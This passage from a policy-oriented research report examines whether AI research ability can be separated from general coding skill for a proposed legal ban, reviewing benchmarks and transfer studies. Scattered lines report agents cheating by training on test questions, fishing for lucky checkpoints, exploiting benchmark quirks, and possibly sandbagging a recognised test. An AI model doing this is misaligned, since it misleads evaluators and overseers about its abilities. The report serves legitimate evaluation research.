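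Model size is a related problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in a large collection of results from openly available models is mostly a proxy for size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the general factor rose reliably with the number of weights across more than 4,000 such models. None of the study's six benchmarks tested coding, and many of the models were modified copies of one another.

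Making a network larger can itself improve a model, unlike releasing it later. If a larger network gets better at AI research along with everything else, that supports the critics of a ban. The correlation does not show whether a developer could prevent the improvement in research by changing what the larger network learns.

### A research limit under correlation

How much would a correlation of 0.68 constrain developers? Let $G$ be a model's general score and $R$ its research score, both in standard units, so that 0 is average and each unit is one standard deviation. Suppose that

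$$R=\rho G+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\varepsilon$ is noise that follows a bell curve. A law sets a cap at $R=1$, which about 16 percent of all models exceed. A developer builds a model with $G=2$, better than about 98 percent of the others. With $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$, the chance that the model falls under the cap is

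$$P(R<1\mid G=2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-2\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

At $\rho=0.9$, the fraction in brackets is −1.84, and about 3 percent of such models fall under the cap. At $\rho=0.68$, it is −0.49, and about 31 percent do.

| Correlation | Under the cap when $G=2$ | Under the cap when $G=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.68 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.86 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3% | less than 0.01% |

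Even with a correlation of 0.68, nearly a third of very good general models would therefore be legal without anyone having tried to limit their research ability. The share drops to 8 percent for models one unit better.

The row for 0.86 corrects for noise in the tests. Two benchmarks in the same category correlate at only 0.79, and noise must explain some of the gap between that and a perfect correlation. If noise explained the whole gap, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be roughly 0.68 divided by 0.79, or 0.86. In that case, only about 8 percent of models with $G=2$ would actually have research ability below the cap, and an inspector using noisy tests would pass others by mistake. The correction is probably too large, since two coding benchmarks can also differ because they test different coding skills.

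All these percentages depend on simplifications. The formula requires an ordinary correlation, but Epoch's 0.68 is a rank correlation. The difference is slight if the data follow a bell curve, where a rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70. The bell curve is a bigger assumption, because frontier models are at the extreme end, where there are few data to check it. Epoch's figure also describes mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, and research ability could correlate with these more or less strongly than they do with each other.

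### Models that nobody tried to separate

Even perfect data on existing models would leave open two explanations for why scores rise together, because benchmark scores would look much the same under both. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

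The difference is crucial for a ban, because a developer could stop paying for research ability and still improve its product in the contingent world, but not in the deep world. Epoch reads Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if training one skill improved all the others. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models learned many tasks just by predicting web text.

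Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers could not have prepared for. If the scores still followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep explanation. Such a test is hard to design when outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

Correlations also can't show how well a developer could separate AI research ability from general coding and reasoning ability if it tried. The 31 percent in the worked example describes models that fell under the cap by accident. A developer with a legal reason to stay under the cap might do much better, or might find that the accidental gaps were mostly noise and that it couldn't produce them on purpose.

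The data contain some hints that developers' choices can move abilities in different directions. Hardy and colleagues found that, after allowing for general ability and size, models tuned to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following test and worse on MuSR, a test of looser reasoning about stories. Different people tuned these models, so other differences in their methods may explain part of the result. Experiments that give identical copies of a model different training avoid this problem.

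There is also very little data on AI research itself. Epoch publishes ratings for mathematics, software engineering and computer security, and its online tool lets users choose their own benchmarks. Someone could use WeirdML, PostTrainBench and a few similar tests to build a rating for AI research, then compare each model's research rating with its general one. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks for a rating in one field, but with so few, one odd result could look like a special talent for research.

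## How models perform on AI research tasks

Several groups now test AI research ability directly by giving an agent a research task, a time limit and some chips, and measuring what it produces. So far, general-purpose models lead. If research depended on a separate skill, models specialised for it should beat general-purpose ones, and a model's rank on these tests should differ from its rank in everyday programming. General-purpose models do best on tasks where a program can score the result, and worst where they have to decide what is worth investigating.

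### Engineering against the clock

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. METR gave the problems to AI agents and human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents, because people gained more from the extra time. The best agents ran on general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

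Newer agents make better use of a long deadline. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems from across the sciences. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the established expert solution on 86 and 81 percent of the problems, respectively, and on average they passed it within two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods. The study compared the agents with existing expert methods, not with people working to the same deadline.

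METR's time horizons have also grown quickly. In its data from March 2025, the length of software task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months. Later analyses of models released since 2023 put the doubling time closer to four months, which would mean eightfold growth each year instead of threefold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are still rising fast, but that METR now has more trouble measuring them. Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks, so they are a better guide to research engineering than to choosing what to research.

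In a spring 2026 test, researchers gave four coding agents a small but complete research project. Each agent had three hours on a home computer with one graphics card to recreate the approach of AlphaZero for Connect Four. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself. In this approach, a neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the estimates to look ahead. The system's games against itself become training data for a better network, and the cycle repeats.

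The researchers then played the finished systems against a solver that never makes a mistake. The first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so a system that moves first and beats the solver has played without a serious error. The systems that Claude Opus 4.7 built beat the solver this way in seven of eight trials. Those that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro built did so in at most two of eight. In January 2026, no frontier agent could do the task reliably.

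All four were general models, and the researchers picked them for their strength on general measures. The wide gap between Opus 4.7 and the others doesn't prove a special talent for research, since one bad move against a perfect player loses the game, so small differences in skill look large. A Claude model also helped write the instructions, which may have favoured Claude.

GPT-5.4 usually stopped long before its three-hour limit. When the researchers shortened the instructions and made them look less like a test, it used most of its time in nearly every trial. This is consistent with the model deliberately underperforming but doesn't prove that it did. An inspector who relied on such scores could underestimate a model's research ability.

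### Training other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can turn a pretrained model into one that answers questions well, a job that AI companies do for every product. An agent receives a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 data-centre chip. It has to find or generate training data, write the training code and submit a better model. The task has 28 versions, which pair each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, from school arithmetic to medical advice. The human baseline is the version of each small model that its own developer trained and released.

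The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, while the developers' own versions averaged 51.1 percent. The untrained models scored 18.1 percent when shown a few worked examples, so much of the gain probably came from learning how to format an answer. Some agents also cheated, for instance by training the models on the test questions.

AI agents sometimes outperform professional developers on narrow tasks. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own release. Google had far more compute, but it was building a model for many uses, while the agent only had to do well on one test.

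Specialisation in programming didn't help. GPT-5.2 scored 21.4, and GPT-5.2 Codex, a version tuned for coding, scored 17.2. Each model ran three times, with standard deviations of about 2 points, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

The clearest mismatch with general scores was at the bottom of the ranking. Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM 4.7, two Chinese models that do well on other benchmarks, did not improve the small models. Their scaffold, the program that turns a model into an agent, may be part of the reason. Rank and colleagues ran both in a generic scaffold, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7, compared with about 20 in OpenAI's own scaffold.

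Newer models have closed much of the gap. For one of the four small models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores of 36.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.8 for Opus 4.8 and 30.3 for Kimi K3, compared with 4.5 for the untrained model and 44.8 for its developer's version. Sol closed 79 percent of the gap between those two versions, while the best agent in March had closed 36 percent across all four small models. Kimi's scores suggest that an apparent gap in research ability can disappear quickly. K2 Thinking had achieved nothing, but K3, in a different scaffold, roughly matched Opus 4.8.

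### Changing how a model learns

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by collecting good data. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve the training algorithm itself, which could benefit every later training run. It starts from saved versions of the code of ten research projects, each with a different kind of algorithm. An agent has four hours on one B300, a newer data-centre chip, to rewrite the code and test ideas with a quick approximate measure. The researchers then run the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use.

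A submission that matches the original algorithm scores 0.1, and perfection scores 1. For anything better than the original, the score is

$$\sigma=0.1+0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_b}{\varphi^*-\varphi_b}$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the quality of the new model, $\varphi_b$ that of the original and $\varphi^*$ that of a perfect one. One task is to shrink a language model without ruining its predictions. The measure is perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and higher for worse. One agent reduced it from 53.4 to 16.2. Chi and colleagues use logarithms here, so the improvement is from 3.98 to 2.79, or 30 percent of the way to zero, and the score is $0.1+0.9\times0.30=0.37$.

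Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191 and Kimi K3 at 0.174. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm. However, there was no human comparison to show how well people would do, and a perfect score on some tasks requires answering every competition mathematics problem correctly.

Of the 263 submissions from agents with a change that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 only adjusted how the training ran, such as its length or settings. The other 122 changed how the model learns and had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The stronger models made such changes more often, which may explain part of the difference.

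Users can choose how much a model reasons before it acts. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of submissions that altered the learning method rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The models therefore already had some of the research ability they seemed to lack at low effort.

Inventing a method is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the agent had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 made no real gain, but reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, which it described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

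Epoch then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Neither matched the human result, which suggests that coming up with ideas is not the only obstacle. OpenAI's internal tests also suggest this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail three quarters of those that involve complex code for running models.

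### Rank in research and rank in programming

The top models don't rank in the same order on research tests as they do in programming. The table compares pairs of leading models, with their scores on a general coding-agent index from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Research test | Better at research | Worse at research | Coding scores, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 67 and 65 |
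| InnovationEval | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 | 65 and about 67 |
| InnovationEval, later models | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | 67 and 70 |

Fable 5.1, the better model at software engineering, beat GPT-6 Astra only on AI4AI-Bench. But gaps of two or three points are small, InnovationEval consists of a single problem, and Owen and Bye think Astra's result came mostly from memory. Astra also has a higher rating than Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166 to 164, even though Fable leads in software engineering, as Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

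AI4AI-Bench has a similar weakness. In one of its tasks, an agent improves the training of a model that solves board puzzles. Several submissions trained the model to imitate a solver's perfect moves instead of learning by trial and error, and received the maximum score of 1.0. Without that task, Kimi K3 would average 0.18 at its highest effort setting and Sol 0.16, which would reverse their order.

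Larger differences in general ability do show up in research scores. On AI4AI-Bench, Opus 5 beat Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5, and Sol beat OpenAI's cheaper Terra and Luna. General ability thus predicts research scores fairly well across a wide range of models but poorly among the few at the top. Ordinary benchmarks correlate with each other in the same way, so the pattern can be explained without assuming a special research skill.

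### Research that no program can score

Programs compute the scores on all of these tests, but people graded the small trial by researchers from Princeton and elsewhere, whose agents could do the engineering but not the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent six days, $3,000 to spend on running Opus 4.8, and additional credit for chips. One agent studied the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other had to design a way to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The human authors who had set the questions scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, respectively.

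The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete manuscripts. The agents' initial hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers found them similar to their own starting hypotheses.

The agents handled setbacks poorly. An agent would test its most ambitious hypothesis on a small or artificial dataset, get a poor result and drop the hypothesis for something weaker. The agent on the personality question planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human reviewers later named, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half their money. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in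 OpenAI's scaffold failed in much the same way.

Some of these failures have little to do with research. The agents misjudged how much time they had, ignored instructions about exploration and exceeded the page limit. Customers who give agents week-long software projects would want the same faults fixed, so developers will probably reduce them without aiming at research. Judging whether a negative result is convincing, or whether a finding is new enough to matter, seems more specific to research.

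The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, which may have affected their scores. The core team is also known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive, and two of its members discuss this possible bias in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into early conclusions.

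### Many attempts at a measurable problem

Anthropic's experiments show what happens when a research problem has a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. The measure was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model after weak teaching}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model's best possible score}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

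Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum, and each started from a different vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems that were not used to develop it, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had apparently exploited peculiarities of the small models and datasets they worked with.

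In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Claude proposed and tested training methods, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. On deception it closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. The conditions favoured Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

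The agents were not very inventive, and 98 percent of the methods they proposed on flattery used the same published technique. Yet Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of that version's safety gap, close to the 72 percent closed by Anthropic's own released version. Anyone setting a limit on research ability would therefore have to consider that a model can improve a stronger one.

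Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Its results support this for problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. The two rejected papers suggest that on open-ended questions, the scarcest ingredient still determines the result. Anthropic considers research with gradable outcomes already practical, and expects designing good measures to become the hard part. In these experiments, people still chose the problems and designed the measures.

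### Predicting which ideas will work

Research taste also includes predicting which ideas will succeed before using compute to test them. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed models pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which had performed better. General models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and able to look up related papers was right 77 percent of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for human experts.

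This experiment is the best evidence that some research skill is separable from general coding and reasoning ability, because models gained the skill only through targeted training. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal limit on AI research ability could leave that training out. But the general models in the experiment are now several generations old. The human experts also did no better than the models that were guessing, so their research taste can't consist mainly of this kind of prediction.

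Specialized training can also improve other research skills. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to generate large numbers of practice tasks in which an agent trains another model. A model can then learn this skill by training on records of the attempts. Such methods suggest that developers have some control over research ability, at least in raising it.

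### How a search program adds to a model

Some of an AI system's research ability comes from outside the model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines the company's general-purpose Gemini models with evolutionary search, a procedure loosely based on natural selection.

A person first writes a program that solves a problem, however badly, and another that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

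1. It picks some of the better programs found so far from a database.
2. It shows them to a Gemini model and requests a change to the code.
3. It runs the altered program and computes its score.
4. It stores the program and score, so that good changes become starting points for later ones.

The model only has to suggest an occasional improvement, because the scoring program discards changes that fail and the database saves the rest. Fifty accepted changes that each improve a program by 1 percent would together make it about 64 percent better, since $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$.

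AlphaEvolve, which uses a general model with no special training in AI research, produced faster code for multiplying matrices on Google's chips. The code shortened the training time of that model's successors in the Gemini family by about 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

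Similarly, RSI-Dojo's developers list several scaffolds for PostTrainBench that raise scores without changing the model, for instance by keeping a tree of the datasets already tried. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent that rewrites its own scaffold could keep extending what an unchanged model achieves. The paper also points out that current safety frameworks schedule tests around new training, so a better scaffold could go unexamined between tests.

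AlphaEvolve still depends on a person to choose the problem and on a score that reflects what that person wants, so it could not have determined whether the agents' findings in the Princeton trial were worth publishing.

### A lasting difference or a lag

The engineering gap shrinks with almost every model release. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 percent two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent. Owen and Bye call progress on InnovationEval exceptionally fast, despite the poor results. Reliability has also improved, but in *ResearchGym*, an agent running on GPT-5 beat the existing method in only one of 15 evaluations. In a single run, it did surpass the solution from a paper highlighted by a leading conference.

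Originality has improved less visibly. *ResearchGym* lists impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agents' failings, and Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the same failings in much stronger models. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents worked on 25 scientific tasks with eight chips and 12 hours each, and mostly used the same standard engineering techniques. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which 936 agents checked one another's numbers reliably but had few new insights. All five models that attempted FrontierML, a test from November 2026 in which agents must design their own experiments and measures, also failed (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026).

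A plausible explanation for the gap is that much recent training relies on automatic checks, and no such check exists for whether a paper is original and well judged. If so, the gap could last for years or close abruptly once someone builds a good enough judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* raises this possibility because the AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, though they might have rejected good ones too.

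The data therefore show a distinct research skill, mainly judgement about open-ended questions, that every general model so far has lacked. No developer has deliberately produced a model that matches its rivals at programming but is much worse at research, as a capability ban would require. The shortfall looks more temporary than permanent, though the evidence for this is stronger for engineering and scored research than for originality.

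Models' weak judgement also offers little safety for now, because people can supply the judgement instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. A test that asked GPT-5.6 Sol for an original paper would rate it harmless, yet the model can do most of a professional team's work on a small post-training job in ten hours. A limit low enough to catch that ability would also catch the other leading coding models.

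## Whether training on one skill improves the others

The general models that lead on research tests may well have been trained on AI research tasks, but their developers publish little about the training data. The models' scores therefore can't show whether research ability would have appeared without such training. Controlled experiments, which change only the training data or the task, are better suited to that question, and many now cover code, mathematics and other reasoning. In them, training on one skill often improves others, especially those already present in the pretraining data, but some skills hardly improve unless the model is trained on them directly.

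### Code in pretraining

Many AI developers came to believe that training a model on code improves its reasoning. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a model with 2.6 billion weights, trained partly on code, outperformed a text-only model five times its size on reasoning tasks, most of which were unrelated to code.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on code improves other skills, using 64 models of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their best recipes started with equal parts code and text and then continued mostly with text. The resulting model scored 8.2 percent higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 percent higher on factual knowledge than a model trained only on text. These gains are relative, so an 8.2 percent gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

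A much larger experiment suggests instead that training on programs can make a model worse at mathematics. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into seven kinds of data, separating pure programs from text that mixes code with explanation. They trained one model on all the data and another without the pure programs, which they replaced with more of the other data. The model trained on the programs was far better at programming but scored 14 percent lower on mathematics and 47 percent lower on olympiad problems. Both models were trained on the mixed text, which Zhao and colleagues think may explain much of the reasoning gain in earlier studies.

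Both models were trained on the same amount of data, so every program included replaced other material. The lower mathematics scores may only mean that the model had less mathematics to learn from. A developer with a larger budget could include both the code and the mathematics.

Training on mathematics data raised scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37 percent, but lowered them by 17 percent on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what code does. Data from different fields is also hard to separate. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), better mathematics data improved the coding of models with 8 billion weights, but more than a million of the samples contained code.

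These results bear on the proposal to leave machine-learning papers out of pretraining. One objection was that papers might help general reasoning, as code seems to. If Zhao and colleagues are right, there is more reason to expect this benefit from papers than from code, because papers mix mathematics with explanation. However, they did not test papers separately.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

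In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. A common version for problems that a program can check, group relative policy optimisation, repeats five steps:

1. The training program gives the model a problem, such as a competition question or a function to write.
2. The model makes a group of attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. A checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
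4. The training program calculates how far each score is above or below the group's average.
5. It adjusts the weights to make every word of an above-average attempt slightly more likely, and every word of a below-average attempt slightly less likely.

The strength of the adjustment for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used 16 attempts per problem. If four of them succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts for +1.7 and each failure for −0.6. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore mostly strengthens things the model can already do some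 of the time.

Training on one skill might also build habits that carry over to other work. The checker scores only the result, but the training update applies to the whole attempt. A successful attempt at a geometry problem might include a fact about triangles, a plan and a second look at a doubtful step. Planning and rechecking help with many more problems than the fact does, so training on thousands of problems reinforces them most consistently. An agent also needs to plan and recheck its work when it debugs a training run.

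### Gains outside the training field

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen3-14B, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, using only mathematics problems. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 13.0 to 55.7 percent. Its scores also rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on programming problems and from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on graduate-level science questions.

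Another copy learned from the same problems by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. It did nearly as well in the competition, with 52.0 percent, but its score fell to 21.9 percent in programming and from 69.2 to 42.3 percent in following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 models that other groups had trained. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed its use of many words that had little to do with the task. Whether training on one skill improves others therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject.

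In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. A copy trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading its answers, improved almost as much, reaching 82.3 percent. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned to program in pretraining, and several kinds of training could bring the skill out.

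Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards helped other model families much less. Since most of these experiments use Qwen, they may overstate how much transfer to expect in other models.

If practice mostly brings out skills a model already has, a ban on research ability is harder to comply with. Pretraining data normally contain plenty of machine-learning code and papers, so training a model for customers could bring out research skills that the developer never meant to teach.

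Agents show the same kind of transfer on tasks closer to research engineering. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They divided their tasks into eight types and trained an 8-billion-weight model on only two, debugging and system administration. On about 300 new tasks of all eight types, its success rate rose from 32.3 to 49.2 percent. Training on all eight types raised it to 53.9 percent. The table lists the gains, in percentage points, for the six types excluded from the narrower training.

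| Task type | Gain without training on this type | Gain with training on all eight types |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 18.5 | 27.7 |
| Graph problems | 25.0 | 40.6 |
| Numerical work | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| Security | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Building software | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Text processing | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Without any direct training, the model made at least half the gain on every type. The wider training used about four times as many tasks, which may account for part of its advantage. The results for individual types are rough because some types had a few dozen test tasks at most.

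Yao and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits. They used records of the agents' work to try to predict which tasks the agents had solved. Predictions based on habits, such as repeating commands or checking the work before finishing, ranked a solved task above an unsolved one 74 percent of the time. Predictions based on the skills an agent had used did so about 55 percent of the time, which is little better than chance.

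However, a habit can accompany success without causing it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for checking their work, the agents checked more but performed no better overall, although penalising repetition did help. Habits also can't replace missing skills. Models first trained on a narrow set of examples gained less from reinforcement learning than models first trained on the same number of varied ones.

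*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer in a larger model, with 35 billion weights, that learned to predict how a computer responds to commands. Training on terminal commands alone improved its predictions for terminal commands by 14.2 points. It also improved its predictions for software engineering by 11.5 points, for web search by 11.8 and for calls to other tools by 5.0.

### Skills that need their own training

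To test how far training in one field helps with others, Cheng and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from one of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on a different field. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables unless they were trained on that kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first three fields are much more common in pretraining data.

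Training in other fields improved performance on easy programming exercises far more than on hard ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained mainly on the harder mathematics problems, the smaller model's competition score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

Some specialised models have very uneven abilities. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model that another group trained mainly on mathematics, solved 47.5 percent of the competition problems, while a model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six fields solved 34.9 percent. On a logic puzzle about matching people to their houses and belongings, the mathematics model scored 0.5 percent and the broader model 45.2 percent. The mathematics model was also worse at programming, so it is not the kind of model a ban would require, which must be excellent at programming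 and poor at research.

Two papers from 2026 found similar gaps. *When Domains Interact* reports that a model trained on puzzles solved about 30 percent of the test puzzles, while training on mathematics, science or logic helped little or not at all with puzzles. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes a model with 4 billion weights that became very good at a marketplace task, but its average performance on five other social tasks did not change. Training on a calendar task made the model considerably worse at a job-interview task.

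Researchers don't agree on which subjects transfer best. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped in every other field it tested, but *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the least transferable subjects. Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice with mathematics made them better at picking code solutions, but practice with code helped little with mathematics. Researchers therefore can't use results from other fields to infer how much research ability would improve, and would have to measure it directly.

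The most important gap for AI research may be in open-ended work. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to everyday requests, from 4.3 to 29.9 percent, while training on chat requests raised it to 61.2 percent. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 percent. IFP also warns that gains on checkable problems may not carry over to messy, real-world tasks. Research taste could lag for the same reason, although judging whether an experiment is worth running is very different from answering everyday requests.

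### A developer that avoids AI research tasks

No experiment has directly tested whether a model trained on no AI research tasks would still be capable of AI research. The closest experiment is in *ML-AutoResearch*, where Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 attempt 555 automatically generated machine-learning tasks. They then trained Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts. Scores on MLGym, a set of machine-learning research tasks, rose by 5.7, 9.1 and 5.9 percent respectively. The largest model's score on another set, MLAgentBench, rose from 0.126 to 0.420.

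These results show that research training works, but not that it is necessary. Cai and colleagues compared their models with copies that had received no extra training, but not with copies trained for equally long on ordinary software tasks. If copies trained that way did as well on the research tests, a developer could not stay under a legal limit just by leaving research tasks out of training. If they barely improved on those tests, a developer could sell a better programming model without making it much better at research.

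Such an experiment would be affordable with small models, but its result might not hold for frontier models. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a study of how pretraining data affect later skills, warns that findings from small models may not extrapolate to larger ones.

Skill at attacking computer systems may be a full-scale precedent for a skill improving without direct training. The UK AI Security Institute thought it might be a by-product of general gains, and according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this and suggests that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, which are easy to check automatically. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without access to Anthropic's training records. They would have the same difficulty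 checking a company's claim that it had not trained a model on AI research tasks.

Even so, a developer that avoided them would probably produce a model capable of research engineering. Customers already pay for most of the engineering skills, so developers have reason to train those skills directly, and that part of research ability hardly depends on transfer. The model would get the necessary knowledge of machine learning from pretraining, unless the developer filtered it out.

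Training on other skills is less certain to improve research taste. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, predicting which ideas would work took targeted training. A model that never practised this might remain weak at it, though people could still supply the judgement.

Banning only research training would therefore probably leave much of the ability to speed up AI research in place. The ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary products, because many customers build their own machine-learning systems, and training a model to fix their training code also teaches it a large part of a research engineer's job.

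## Whether research ability can be removed from a model

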